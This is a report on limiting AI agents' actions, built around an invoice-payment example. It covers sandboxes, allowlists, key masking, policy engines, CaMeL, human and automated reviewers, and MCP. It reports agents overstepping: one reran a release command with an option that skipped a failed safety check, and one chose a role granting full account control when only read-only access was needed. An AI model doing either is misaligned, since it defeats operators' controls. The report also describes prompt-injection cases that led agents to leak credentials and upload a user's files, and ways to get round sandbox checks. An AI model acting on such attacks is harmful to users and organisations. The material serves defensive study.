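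Memory, processor time and running time need separate limits, because the library could also freeze the computer without touching a forbidden file. One tool call may run a compiler that needs gigabytes of memory, while another reads a file and needs almost none. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains how Linux control groups handle this. An operator puts the agent's processes into a group and sets two memory limits for it. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the processes down and reclaims memory, and above the hard limit it kills them. The operator can also freeze or kill the whole group at once, for instance when a tool call passes its deadline. Killing the whole group matters for later steps because a tool with only some of its processes killed might leave an unfinished file for the next agent to read.

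Sandlock uses a supervisor process instead of control groups. The supervisor counts the memory a program requests and can cap processor use by repeatedly pausing and resuming the program. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code but concede that control groups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

### Outbound allowlists

An outbound allowlist names the only servers that an agent may contact. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how the system enforces it, as OpenAI found on Windows.

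The first sandbox prototype for Codex did not require administrator rights. To block internet access, Wiesen's team changed network settings that programs normally check before they connect, so that their traffic went to an address that didn't work. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Some harmless programs would have done so simply because of how they handle networking.

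The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from that account, whatever each program's settings. This makes set-up more complicated, and an administrator has to approve it once. OpenAI had also considered three isolation features that come with Windows. It rejected one as too narrow for the many tools a developer uses, another because the agent would have worked in a throwaway desktop away from the user's real files, and the third because it would have opened those files to other untrusted programs.

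Even an enforced allowlist usually checks only the name of the server. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it cannot inspect what a command sends. Anthropic warns that code may therefore reach an unlisted server by giving the proxy a permitted name. Whoever controls a permitted domain can also redirect it to a machine inside the company's own network. Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses, though OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that this check reduces the risk without removing it. Sandlock looks up each name once at the start and keeps that address for the rest of the run.

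Sandlock can also apply rules to individual web requests, so an agent could read from a service but not upload to it. For encrypted traffic, this requires the agent's programs to trust a certificate that lets the proxy read everything they send.

### Placeholder keys

An agent often needs a key or password to use a service, and it can leak whatever it can read. In a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Training the model to resist hidden instructions helps little here, because the instruction came from the user.

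A gateway can keep the real key out of the sandbox altogether. Claude Code's version, which it calls masking, works in three steps:

1. The harness gives the sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder where the key would normally be.
2. The command puts the placeholder into its request, as it would a real key.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

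If the command leaks the placeholder, the thief gets a string that no service accepts. Unless the user ties a key to particular servers, the proxy supplies it to every server on the allowlist. Nono, an open-source sandbox, issues a separate placeholder for each tool call, and the placeholder expires when the call ends, according to Help Net Security's *Nono*.

The gateway can check what a request would do as well as where it is going. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all exchanges with GitHub, a site where developers store code. The proxy confirms that the agent is only changing the branch of the project assigned to it before attaching the real credential. The cloud version of Codex instead makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and deletes them before the agent starts.

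A placeholder protects the key from theft but not from misuse, because the agent can still do anything the gateway will sign on its behalf.

### What NVIDIA's security team requires

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* turns these techniques into nine controls. They come from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team considers three mandatory because they block the most serious attacks it has carried out through prompt injection.

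| Control | Status | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved places | Required | Theft of data, and remote control of the computer |
| Block writes outside the working folder | Required | Planting code that runs later, outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Changing start-up commands that often run outside the sandbox |
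| Block reads outside the working folder | Recommended | Exploring the computer and finding secrets |
| Sandbox the whole development program and everything it starts | Recommended | Escape through helper programs that have full access |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Escape through a bug in the host's kernel |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Reuse of an old approval for a new, harmful action |
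| Inject secrets from outside | Recommended | Exposure of keys to the agent |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A build-up of code and secrets worth stealing |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules because the harness cannot monitor or control other programs that its commands launch. Attackers often exploit this gap by using an approved tool to call a forbidden one.

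Claude Code and Codex both restrict writes roughly as required when their sandboxes are on, but they depart from the recommendations in other ways. Both let sandboxed commands read files almost anywhere by default. When a user approves a new domain, Claude Code allows it for the rest of the session, which NVIDIA calls inadequate.

### What the developers measured

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts make the tool much more convenient, and may also make it safer if people read the remaining ones more carefully. But Anthropic doesn't report whether they do, or how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The 84% figure is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own product.

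A sandbox helps only when it is turned on. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode, according to OpenAI, while Claude Code leaves it off until the user enables it. Prasakis surveyed 80 people and found that fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited mostly through his own contacts and university forums and treats the result as anecdotal. If anything, his sample probably overstates sandbox use in the wider population, since people in security courses and start-ups are more likely to have heard of sandboxes.

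### How harm gets past a working sandbox

A permitted service can have functions that the person who permitted it didn't consider. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist. Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address. It changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

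Longer lists make this harder to manage. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the documentation for agents on GitLab's software-development platform, describes a list of more than a hundred recommended domains. They include general cloud-storage services, where an attacker can open an account. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that turning it on could let data escape.

Harm can also come from trusted software that acts on files the agent wrote. The agent may be unable to run a forbidden command, but it can write the command into a settings file or build script that a program outside the sandbox later runs. This is why NVIDIA wants configuration files locked even inside the working folder. Claude Code protects a long list of them, but no list can cover every file that another program might execute. Its documentation describes a user who lets Docker run outside the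 sandbox because it doesn't work inside. Claude can then edit the file that controls what Docker does.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages. It also doesn't cover local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. These servers run with the user's full access unless the user runs all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

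Some products keep running when the sandbox fails to start. Claude Code does this by default if a required component is missing, though a setting makes it exit instead. GitLab's agents use the same sandbox software from Anthropic, and GitLab documents the same behaviour. If the software is absent or lacks the necessary privileges, the job runs without it and logs a warning. The network rules then no longer apply, so the job can reach anything its host machine can.

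GitLab has a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes the job fail instead of running without a sandbox. Projects cannot turn it off, but a project that supplies its own software image can get around it, because GitLab only checks that a command with the right name exists, and the project decides what that command does. A firewall outside the job is a better guarantee, because the project doesn't control it. Sandlock will not run on a version of Linux that cannot enforce its rules, whereas the usual default is to run anyway.

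Most of these failures involve the custom parts around the isolation technique. Anthropic likewise says that in its own products, the proxy it wrote itself failed, while gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machines held up.

### Can anyone grade a sandbox?

The word "sandbox" can mean anything from a few settings that a program may ignore to a separate virtual machine. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them. His blog post, *How we contain Claude across products*, praises an Anthropic article of the same title.

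TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes one attempt at a common standard. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026, scores a product separately on isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. The scale for strength runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
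- 1: the limit works only if the program cooperates.
- 2: other software enforces the limit, and an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can lift it while the program runs.
- 4: the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all.

On this scale, OpenAI's first network block on Windows would score 1, because programs could ignore it. A key that never enters the sandbox would score 4.

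The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if a product scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. That threshold looks too generous, because the scale measures how firmly a rule is enforced but not whether the rule permits too much. Cowork would probably have met the threshold, since it kept the rest of the user's disk and the user's own credentials out of the virtual machine, and a proxy checked where its traffic went. The user's files still left through an approved address.

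The taxonomy also advises combining several products and taking the highest score on each layer. This works only if the products cover the same programs. For example, a strong network limit on shell commands doesn't help when the agent fetches a page with a tool the limit doesn't cover. So far, the project has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation rather than hands-on tests.

### The wrong payment still goes through

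Suppose the company gives its payer agent an excellent sandbox. The payer runs in its own microVM, where it can write to only one folder and contact only the bank. The bank's key stays in a gateway outside the sandbox. The payer then receives the record for 125,000 euros.

The payer sends an ordinary payment request to the bank's address, which is on the allowlist. The gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key, and the bank pays. A finer rule, such as one that permits only payment requests, would make no difference, because a request for 125,000 euros has the same form and destination as one for 1,250. Resource limits don't prevent the repeated payments that follow a timeout either, because a few extra requests use almost no memory or processor time. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly leaves inaccurate output to the user.

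Separate sandboxes would still limit other damage. Wang and Zheng propose dividing a task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted documents has no network access. If the reader agent worked this way, a hidden line in an invoice couldn't make it send the company's files to a stranger. The line could still make the reader record a false amount and pass it to the checker, because the workflow needs that record. Dividing a task among agents doesn't create these boundaries automatically. In Claude Code, for example, subagents use the same sandbox configuration as the agent that started them.

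Octopus Deploy, which sells software-deployment tools, distinguishes local agents, which work on one person's computer with broad access to files and commands, from shared agents, which an organisation builds for a specific task. It argues that "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents because they act only through their tools, which are typically ordinary web services that companies already know how to secure with accounts, permissions and network rules.

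This argument is largely right about the payer, whose one dangerous ability is calling the bank. A microVM around the model adds little protection against a wrong call, and the bank account's own permissions matter more. But the argument is weaker for tools that run code or open files from strangers. The reader has to process whatever PDF a supplier sends, and a flaw in the PDF software could let an attacker take over the machine it runs on. Octopus Deploy itself cites several platforms that keep the model outside the sandbox and run the tools inside it. For the invoice company, that would mean isolating the PDF software and restricting the requests the payer can send to the bank.

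## How are an agent's tool calls limited?

Even in a perfect sandbox, the payer agent can request a bank payment of any amount. The next chance to stop a wrong payment is at the tool call, which specifies an invoice, an account and an amount. The harness, or a gateway behind it, can carry out the call or block it.

Suppose the company has capped payments at 10,000 euros a day. The call to pay 125,000 euros could then face six checks:

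1. *Is the tool available?* The harness tells each model which tools it can use. The reader agent has no payment tool, so no text in an invoice can make it pay anyone. The payer needs one to do its job.
2. *Do the arguments fit the schema?* A schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields and types that a call must have. It would reject a missing account number, but 125000 is a valid amount.
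3. *Does the policy allow this call?* A policy engine is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each action according to written rules. One rule might allow payments only to accounts in the company's supplier file, and this account is in the file.
4. *Do earlier actions change the answer?* The engine adds the 125,000 euros to the day's other payments. The total is over the cap, so it refuses the call.
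5. *Is there any budget left?* This limit covers the agent's own consumption. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes caps on each user's requests, on the amount of text a model processes for them, and on how long they hold connections open. An agent stuck in a loop of retries would hit the cap on requests.
6. *Does a person have to approve?* The company might require this for any payment above 5,000 euros.

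### Instructions and enforced rules

The company could instead write "never pay more than 10,000 euros a day" in the payer's instructions. The model would probably follow this instruction most of the time, but other text in the prompt, including instructions hidden in an invoice, could override it. The model would also have to work out the day's total from whatever history is still in its prompt, which wouldn't include payments made by another copy of the agent.

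A policy engine checks a tool call by comparing two numbers, and nothing written in an invoice can change the result. AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, puts this check in a gateway between the agents and their tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security staff can change the rules without changing the agent's code. AWS explains on its security blog that once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule allows.

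Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, argues that agents need such rules because they keep looking for a way to finish the task, which is also what makes them useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from the company's incident log. A command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

AWS reports that in tests of Strands Agents, its toolkit for building agents, agents passed 82.5% of runs with simple instructions in the prompt and 100% with "steering hooks", code that intervenes while the agent runs. AWS was testing its own product, and steering hooks differ somewhat from policy engines, so the 100% doesn't measure how well policy engines work.

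A policy engine can consistently enforce a rule that is wrong. For example, AgentCore lets people write rules in ordinary English and converts them to Cedar, AWS's policy language. If the conversion turns a cap on the day's total into a cap on each payment, the engine will enforce the wrong cap.

### Least privilege for a single task

Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the access its current task needs. Companies often grant much more. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* points out that a script that reads a log file generally has the same permissions as one that deletes it. Trusted Remote Execution (Rex) addresses this by checking every system operation in an agent's script against a Cedar policy. Agents can also request too much access. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude had to set up read-only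 access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

The payer only needs access to pay one invoice. A separate service could give it a credential valid for one payment, to one account, for ten minutes, instead of a permanent bank key. An attacker who stole the credential after it expired couldn't use it. The nono sandbox applies the same idea to each tool call, with placeholder keys that expire when the call ends. An expiring credential can still authorize a wrong payment, though. If the service takes the amount from the reader's record, it will issue a valid credential for 125,000 euros.

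Writing a separate policy for every task by hand would take far too long. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore have a language model write the policy and use conventional software to control changes to it:

1. Before the agent has read any outside data, a model turns the user's request into rules. One rule might allow messages only to a particular colleague.
2. The software compares every tool call with the rules. It applies prohibitions first and refuses anything that no rule allows.
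3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical formula always holds, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no additional calls, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

A policy that limits an agent's tool calls can change automatically only if the new version allows no calls that the old one blocked. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if a malicious document has fooled the model that proposes the changes.

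Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. The agent must complete ordinary tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions, and the benchmark measures how many tasks it completes and how many attacks succeed. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the number of completed tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A simpler defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse on both security and usefulness, because it could not allow one use of a tool and forbid another.

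These runs approved every expansion of the policy automatically, as a careless user might. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the results mostly show that GPT-4o can write sensible rules. Its initial rules alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of policy changes needed a decision, so the reviewer had much less to read than someone who approves individual calls.

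*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that malicious tool results could loosen the restrictions. The approval step largely prevents such loosening if someone reads the requests before approving them, but Progent still depends on good policies. Shi and colleagues also accept that Progent cannot stop harm done using only the permissions the task needs.

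Automatic narrowing could even prevent an agent from correcting an error. In one of their examples, the agent looks up the user's messaging name, and the policy then allows messages only to that name. If a policy narrowed similarly after the reader had recorded the invoice as 125,000 euros, it would allow only a payment of that amount. If the agent later noticed the mistake and tried to pay the correct 1,250 euros, the policy would block the payment.

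### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some tool calls are harmful only in combination. An agent may need to read customer data for one part of its job and contact outside websites for another, but a website request made after the agent has read the data could leak it. A rule applied to each call separately cannot take the earlier call into account.

AWS's Strands Box, which came out in 2026 as a developer preview, keeps a history for this purpose. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes how it works. The agent runs in an operating-system sandbox, and its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each go through a checkpoint. All four checkpoints consult the same policy engine and write to the same history, so a rule can connect actions that use different tools. The examples include:

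- a cap of $100 a day on payments through a particular service;
- a limit of three posts in ten minutes on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with an error message that names the rule so that the agent knows to wait;
- a ban on outbound web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whether a shell command or a Python script did the reading;
- permission to publish code only after the tests have passed.

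The rules are written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a Dogwood rule can check whether something happened within a period, how often, with how many different values, and what the amounts add up to. A rule can also require details to match. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for Dogwood in AgentCore, one rule allows a share sale only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The invoice company could likewise require the checker's approval of the same invoice and amount. The payer could then no longer change the amount after the check, but the checker would still have approved 125,000 euros.

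A history rule can easily look right but fail because of whether it counts requested or completed actions. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, a policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet, whereas adding up requested transfers would block the third. Similarly, if the bank is slow and the payer repeats its request, a rule against paying an invoice twice will allow the repeat if it checks only completed payments. Checking requests would stop the repeat, but a supplier may go unpaid if the original request never reached the bank.

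A cap can also fail if the history it relies on covers too little. In AgentCore, the history covers one session, and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. If the company opened a session for each invoice, its daily cap of 10,000 euros would become a cap of 10,000 euros per invoice, and twelve wrong payments of 9,000 euros could go through in a day. A bank limit on the account would avoid this problem. AgentCore's rules also can't use history from more than 24 hours ago, so they can't enforce a monthly budget.

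When Progent refuses a tool call, by default it tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This is risky for payments, because the agent might split the 125,000 euros into instalments of 9,000. The running total would block a second instalment on the same day, but not necessarily one on the next day. Progent can also end the run or ask the user after a refusal, and either would be better here.

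Strands Box's designers acknowledge that when a user gives the agent direct access to a file, the operating system guards that file and the agent's reads don't appear in the history. If someone grants access to the customer-data folder this way, the ban on outbound requests never takes effect. Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, says Strands Box requires trusting more code than simpler sandboxes do, including complex interpreters, and that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. According to Help Net Security, he also concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but says the best coding agents already write them well. A company that has an agent write its rules should check them carefully, since the agent's mistakes could end up in the safeguard.

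Another drawback of Dogwood's memory is that AWS's tools for mathematically analysing a set of Cedar policies don't work on rules that refer to the past. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language partly for this reason, and that the open-source interpreter is for experiments, not production. Any history-based rule also needs a record with reliable times and authentic entries, because an agent that could edit the record could get around the rule.

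### Planning before reading

Permission rules limit the effect of a bad instruction after the agent has accepted it. Another approach is to design the agent so that outside text cannot choose its actions in the first place. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to do this:

| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
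|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, but the agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for its own document |
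| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify a value that the planner uses |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

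The best-known system of the "code, then execute" type is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. For the invoice task, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request, "pay this invoice". It writes a short program that extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the company's files and makes the payment.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the amount from the invoice.
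3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its origin. The amount comes from the invoice and the account number from the company's files.
4. Before each tool call, the software can apply rules about origins, such as one that forbids payments to an account number taken from an invoice.

A hidden line in the invoice could not make the agent redirect the payment or email a stranger, because the program contains no such steps. But it could still make the reading model return 125,000, and so could an ordinary misreading. A rule based on where data comes from would not help much. The amount always comes from the invoice, so treating such amounts as untrusted would send every payment to a person. Restricting the answer to a number, as in the map-reduce pattern, has the same weakness, because 125,000 is a valid number.

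*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's programs are hard to analyse in advance because they use a flexible form of Python. It proposes a simpler language with explicit conditions and bounded loops. It also treats CaMeL as an addition to sandboxing, not a substitute for it.

### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection applies to one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In the test, an orchestrator had to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated this text as data, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The messaging agent treated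 the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, and its planning model added sending the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents loses the protection if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result in a request to another. Outside text can then become part of an agent's instructions. In the invoice workflow, a supplier could put an instruction in the company name field, and the notifier might receive it as part of the request to write an email.

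Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction, while the data arrives as named values that the model can use but not read. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but they caution that it is not immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model.

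The protection made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks for agent teams, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. One reason is that the planning model must write its program before seeing any results. A company with a strong model would give up about one task in seven for protection against attacks that rarely succeeded in these tests. This could be worthwhile for payments, where one successful attack is expensive, but probably not for low-risk work.

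The separation may also make accidental errors harder to catch. If the payer's planning model has no access to the amount, it cannot flag 125,000 euros as a strange price for a small order, so another component would have to check the value.

### When people approve by habit

The last resort is to ask a person, but alert fatigue can weaken this check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can do almost anything.

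Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. Even so, the decline within a session is what one would expect if frequent requests wear people down.

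People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections may reflect taste more than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. The invoice company should therefore ask for approval rarely, perhaps only above 5,000 euros, and show the original invoice next to the amount. A person who saw only the reader's record would be in the same position as the checker agent.

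### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Human review would have added little, since the testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands the model missed.

Auto mode lets read-only tools and edits to files within the project run without review. For other actions, the reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it checks the same information again with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so a persuasive argument from the agent or a hidden instruction in a document can't directly influence the review.

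Anthropic measured both kinds of mistake:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 70% of runs with 300 such calls would have at least one false block if errors are independent. The agent can usually continue by another route, and Claude Code asks the user to take over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

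The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidental errors because it concerns agents that went too far in carrying out a user's request. But it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

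Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate from a separate stress test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, but the result suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has set the limits. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

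Hand-overs are a problem here, as they are for CaMeL. To a subagent, the orchestrator's request looks like a message from the user, so everything in it appears to have the user's permission. Anthropic therefore reviews the task when the orchestrator delegates it, then reviews the subagent's actions before the results return to the orchestrator.

An automatic reviewer of this kind would probably not help with the misread invoice. It would receive the user's request to pay suppliers and the agent's call to pay one of them 125,000 euros. It might flag the amount as suspicious, but it could not check the amount against the invoice, because the invoice is a tool result and the reviewer doesn't receive those. For the same reason, it can't determine whether the agent found or made up an item that the user never mentioned. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results makes the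 reviewer more resistant to prompt injection.

### An error of 900 euros

Suppose the reader makes a smaller mistake, swapping the first two digits of 1,250 and recording 2,150 euros, which is 900 too much. The table compares this error with the original one and with a repeated payment after a timeout.

| Check | 125,000 euros instead of 1,250 | A second payment of 1,250 euros | 2,150 euros instead of 1,250 |
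|---|---|---|---|
| Tool available | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Schema | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Supplier and account on file | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| One payment request per invoice | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| Daily cap of 10,000 euros | Refuses | Allows, if the day's total stays under the cap | Allows, if the day's total stays under the cap |
| Budget for requests | Allows | Allows, unless there are many repeats | Allows |
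| Human approval above 5,000 euros | Asks | Does not ask | Does not ask |

A stricter cap would not solve the problem, because the wrong amount looks like a correct one. A cap low enough to block the 2,150 euro payment would also stop the company from paying its ordinary invoices.

The cap does limit how fast the company can lose money. If the reader made the same mistake on every invoice from this supplier, the cap would allow four payments of 2,150 euros a day, for a daily overpayment of 3,600 euros. Over 20 working days, the company would overpay by 72,000 euros. The final loss depends on how soon someone notices, and the cap gives nobody a reason to check because it never blocks a payment.

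Limits on tool calls can catch an action that is forbidden, too large, too frequent, out of order or based on data from the wrong source. They cannot catch a false value that looks normal unless they have something to compare it with. If the company's purchasing system recorded an order for 1,250 euros, a simple rule could require the payment to match the order, and it would block a payment of 2,150 euros as well as one of 125,000. The rule would have to take the order amount from the purchasing system itself, not from the reader's record.

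## What do common protocols standardise, and do they contain errors?

A common protocol standardises the format of messages, so that tools and agents from different developers can exchange them and ordinary software can check them on the way. For example, software that compares a payment with a purchase order must be able to find the amount and the order number in each message. If every developer invents a format, someone has to rewrite that rule for each pair of systems.

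### From KQML to the Agentic AI Foundation

Researchers designed languages for software agents long before today's chatbots. The encyclopaedia article *Agent Communications Language* names KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which Tim Finin and colleagues presented in 1994, and FIPA-ACL, from a consortium called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both label each message with its purpose, such as asking or telling. Under FIPA-ACL's rules, an agent may inform another only of something it believes. The reader in the invoice workflow would have followed that rule, since 125,000 was the only figure it had.

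The protocols now in use came with language models. Anthropic introduced MCP, which connects AI applications to tools and data, in November 2024. According to Bhagwat (2026), in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, Google introduced A2A, which lets agents hand tasks to one another, on 9 April 2025. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on A2A that June (Linux Foundation, 2025).

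Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up in December 2025. MCP was one of its founding projects (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A2A joined on 17 August 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes bringing the protocols under one foundation as a push towards systems that let a company change its AI provider without rebuilding every connection.

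Ecma International (2025), a standards body in Geneva, published a third protocol, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), on 10 December 2025 as five standards and a technical report. NLIP defines a common message format for conversations between people and agents, or between agents, in place of a separate interface for every service.

### How an MCP tool call works

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles. The *host* is the application that contains the model, so it includes the harness. A *server* is a program that offers tools, such as one a bank runs for payments. A *client* is the part of the host that connects to one server, so each server has its own client. The host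 keeps the full conversation, and no server can see into another.

If the payer agent used the bank's server, a payment would go as follows:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema for the call. An entry may also have an output schema for the result.
2. The host puts the list into the model's prompt. The model chooses the payment tool and fills in the account, amount and currency.
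3. The client sends the call, and the server checks the arguments before it runs the tool.
4. The server returns a result, either as free text or as named fields.

In step 4 the server can also request more information instead of guessing. If an invoice gives no currency, for example, the bank's server could return a form requesting it, and the client would repeat the call with the answer added.

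Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A *protocol error* means the request itself is wrong, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist. A *tool execution error* means the request was well formed but the tool could not carry it out, perhaps because a date was in the past. The server marks a tool execution error with the field `isError` and describes the problem in text that the model can use to correct its next call.

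Servers can also attach hints about how each tool behaves. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes four: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server gives no hints, a client should assume the worst on all four. A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

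These hints fit payments badly. The post contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and a payment adds a transaction without deleting anything. The developer of a payment server could therefore honestly mark the tool as non-destructive, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would let the payment through. None of the four hints covers whether anyone can undo the action, which matters most here.

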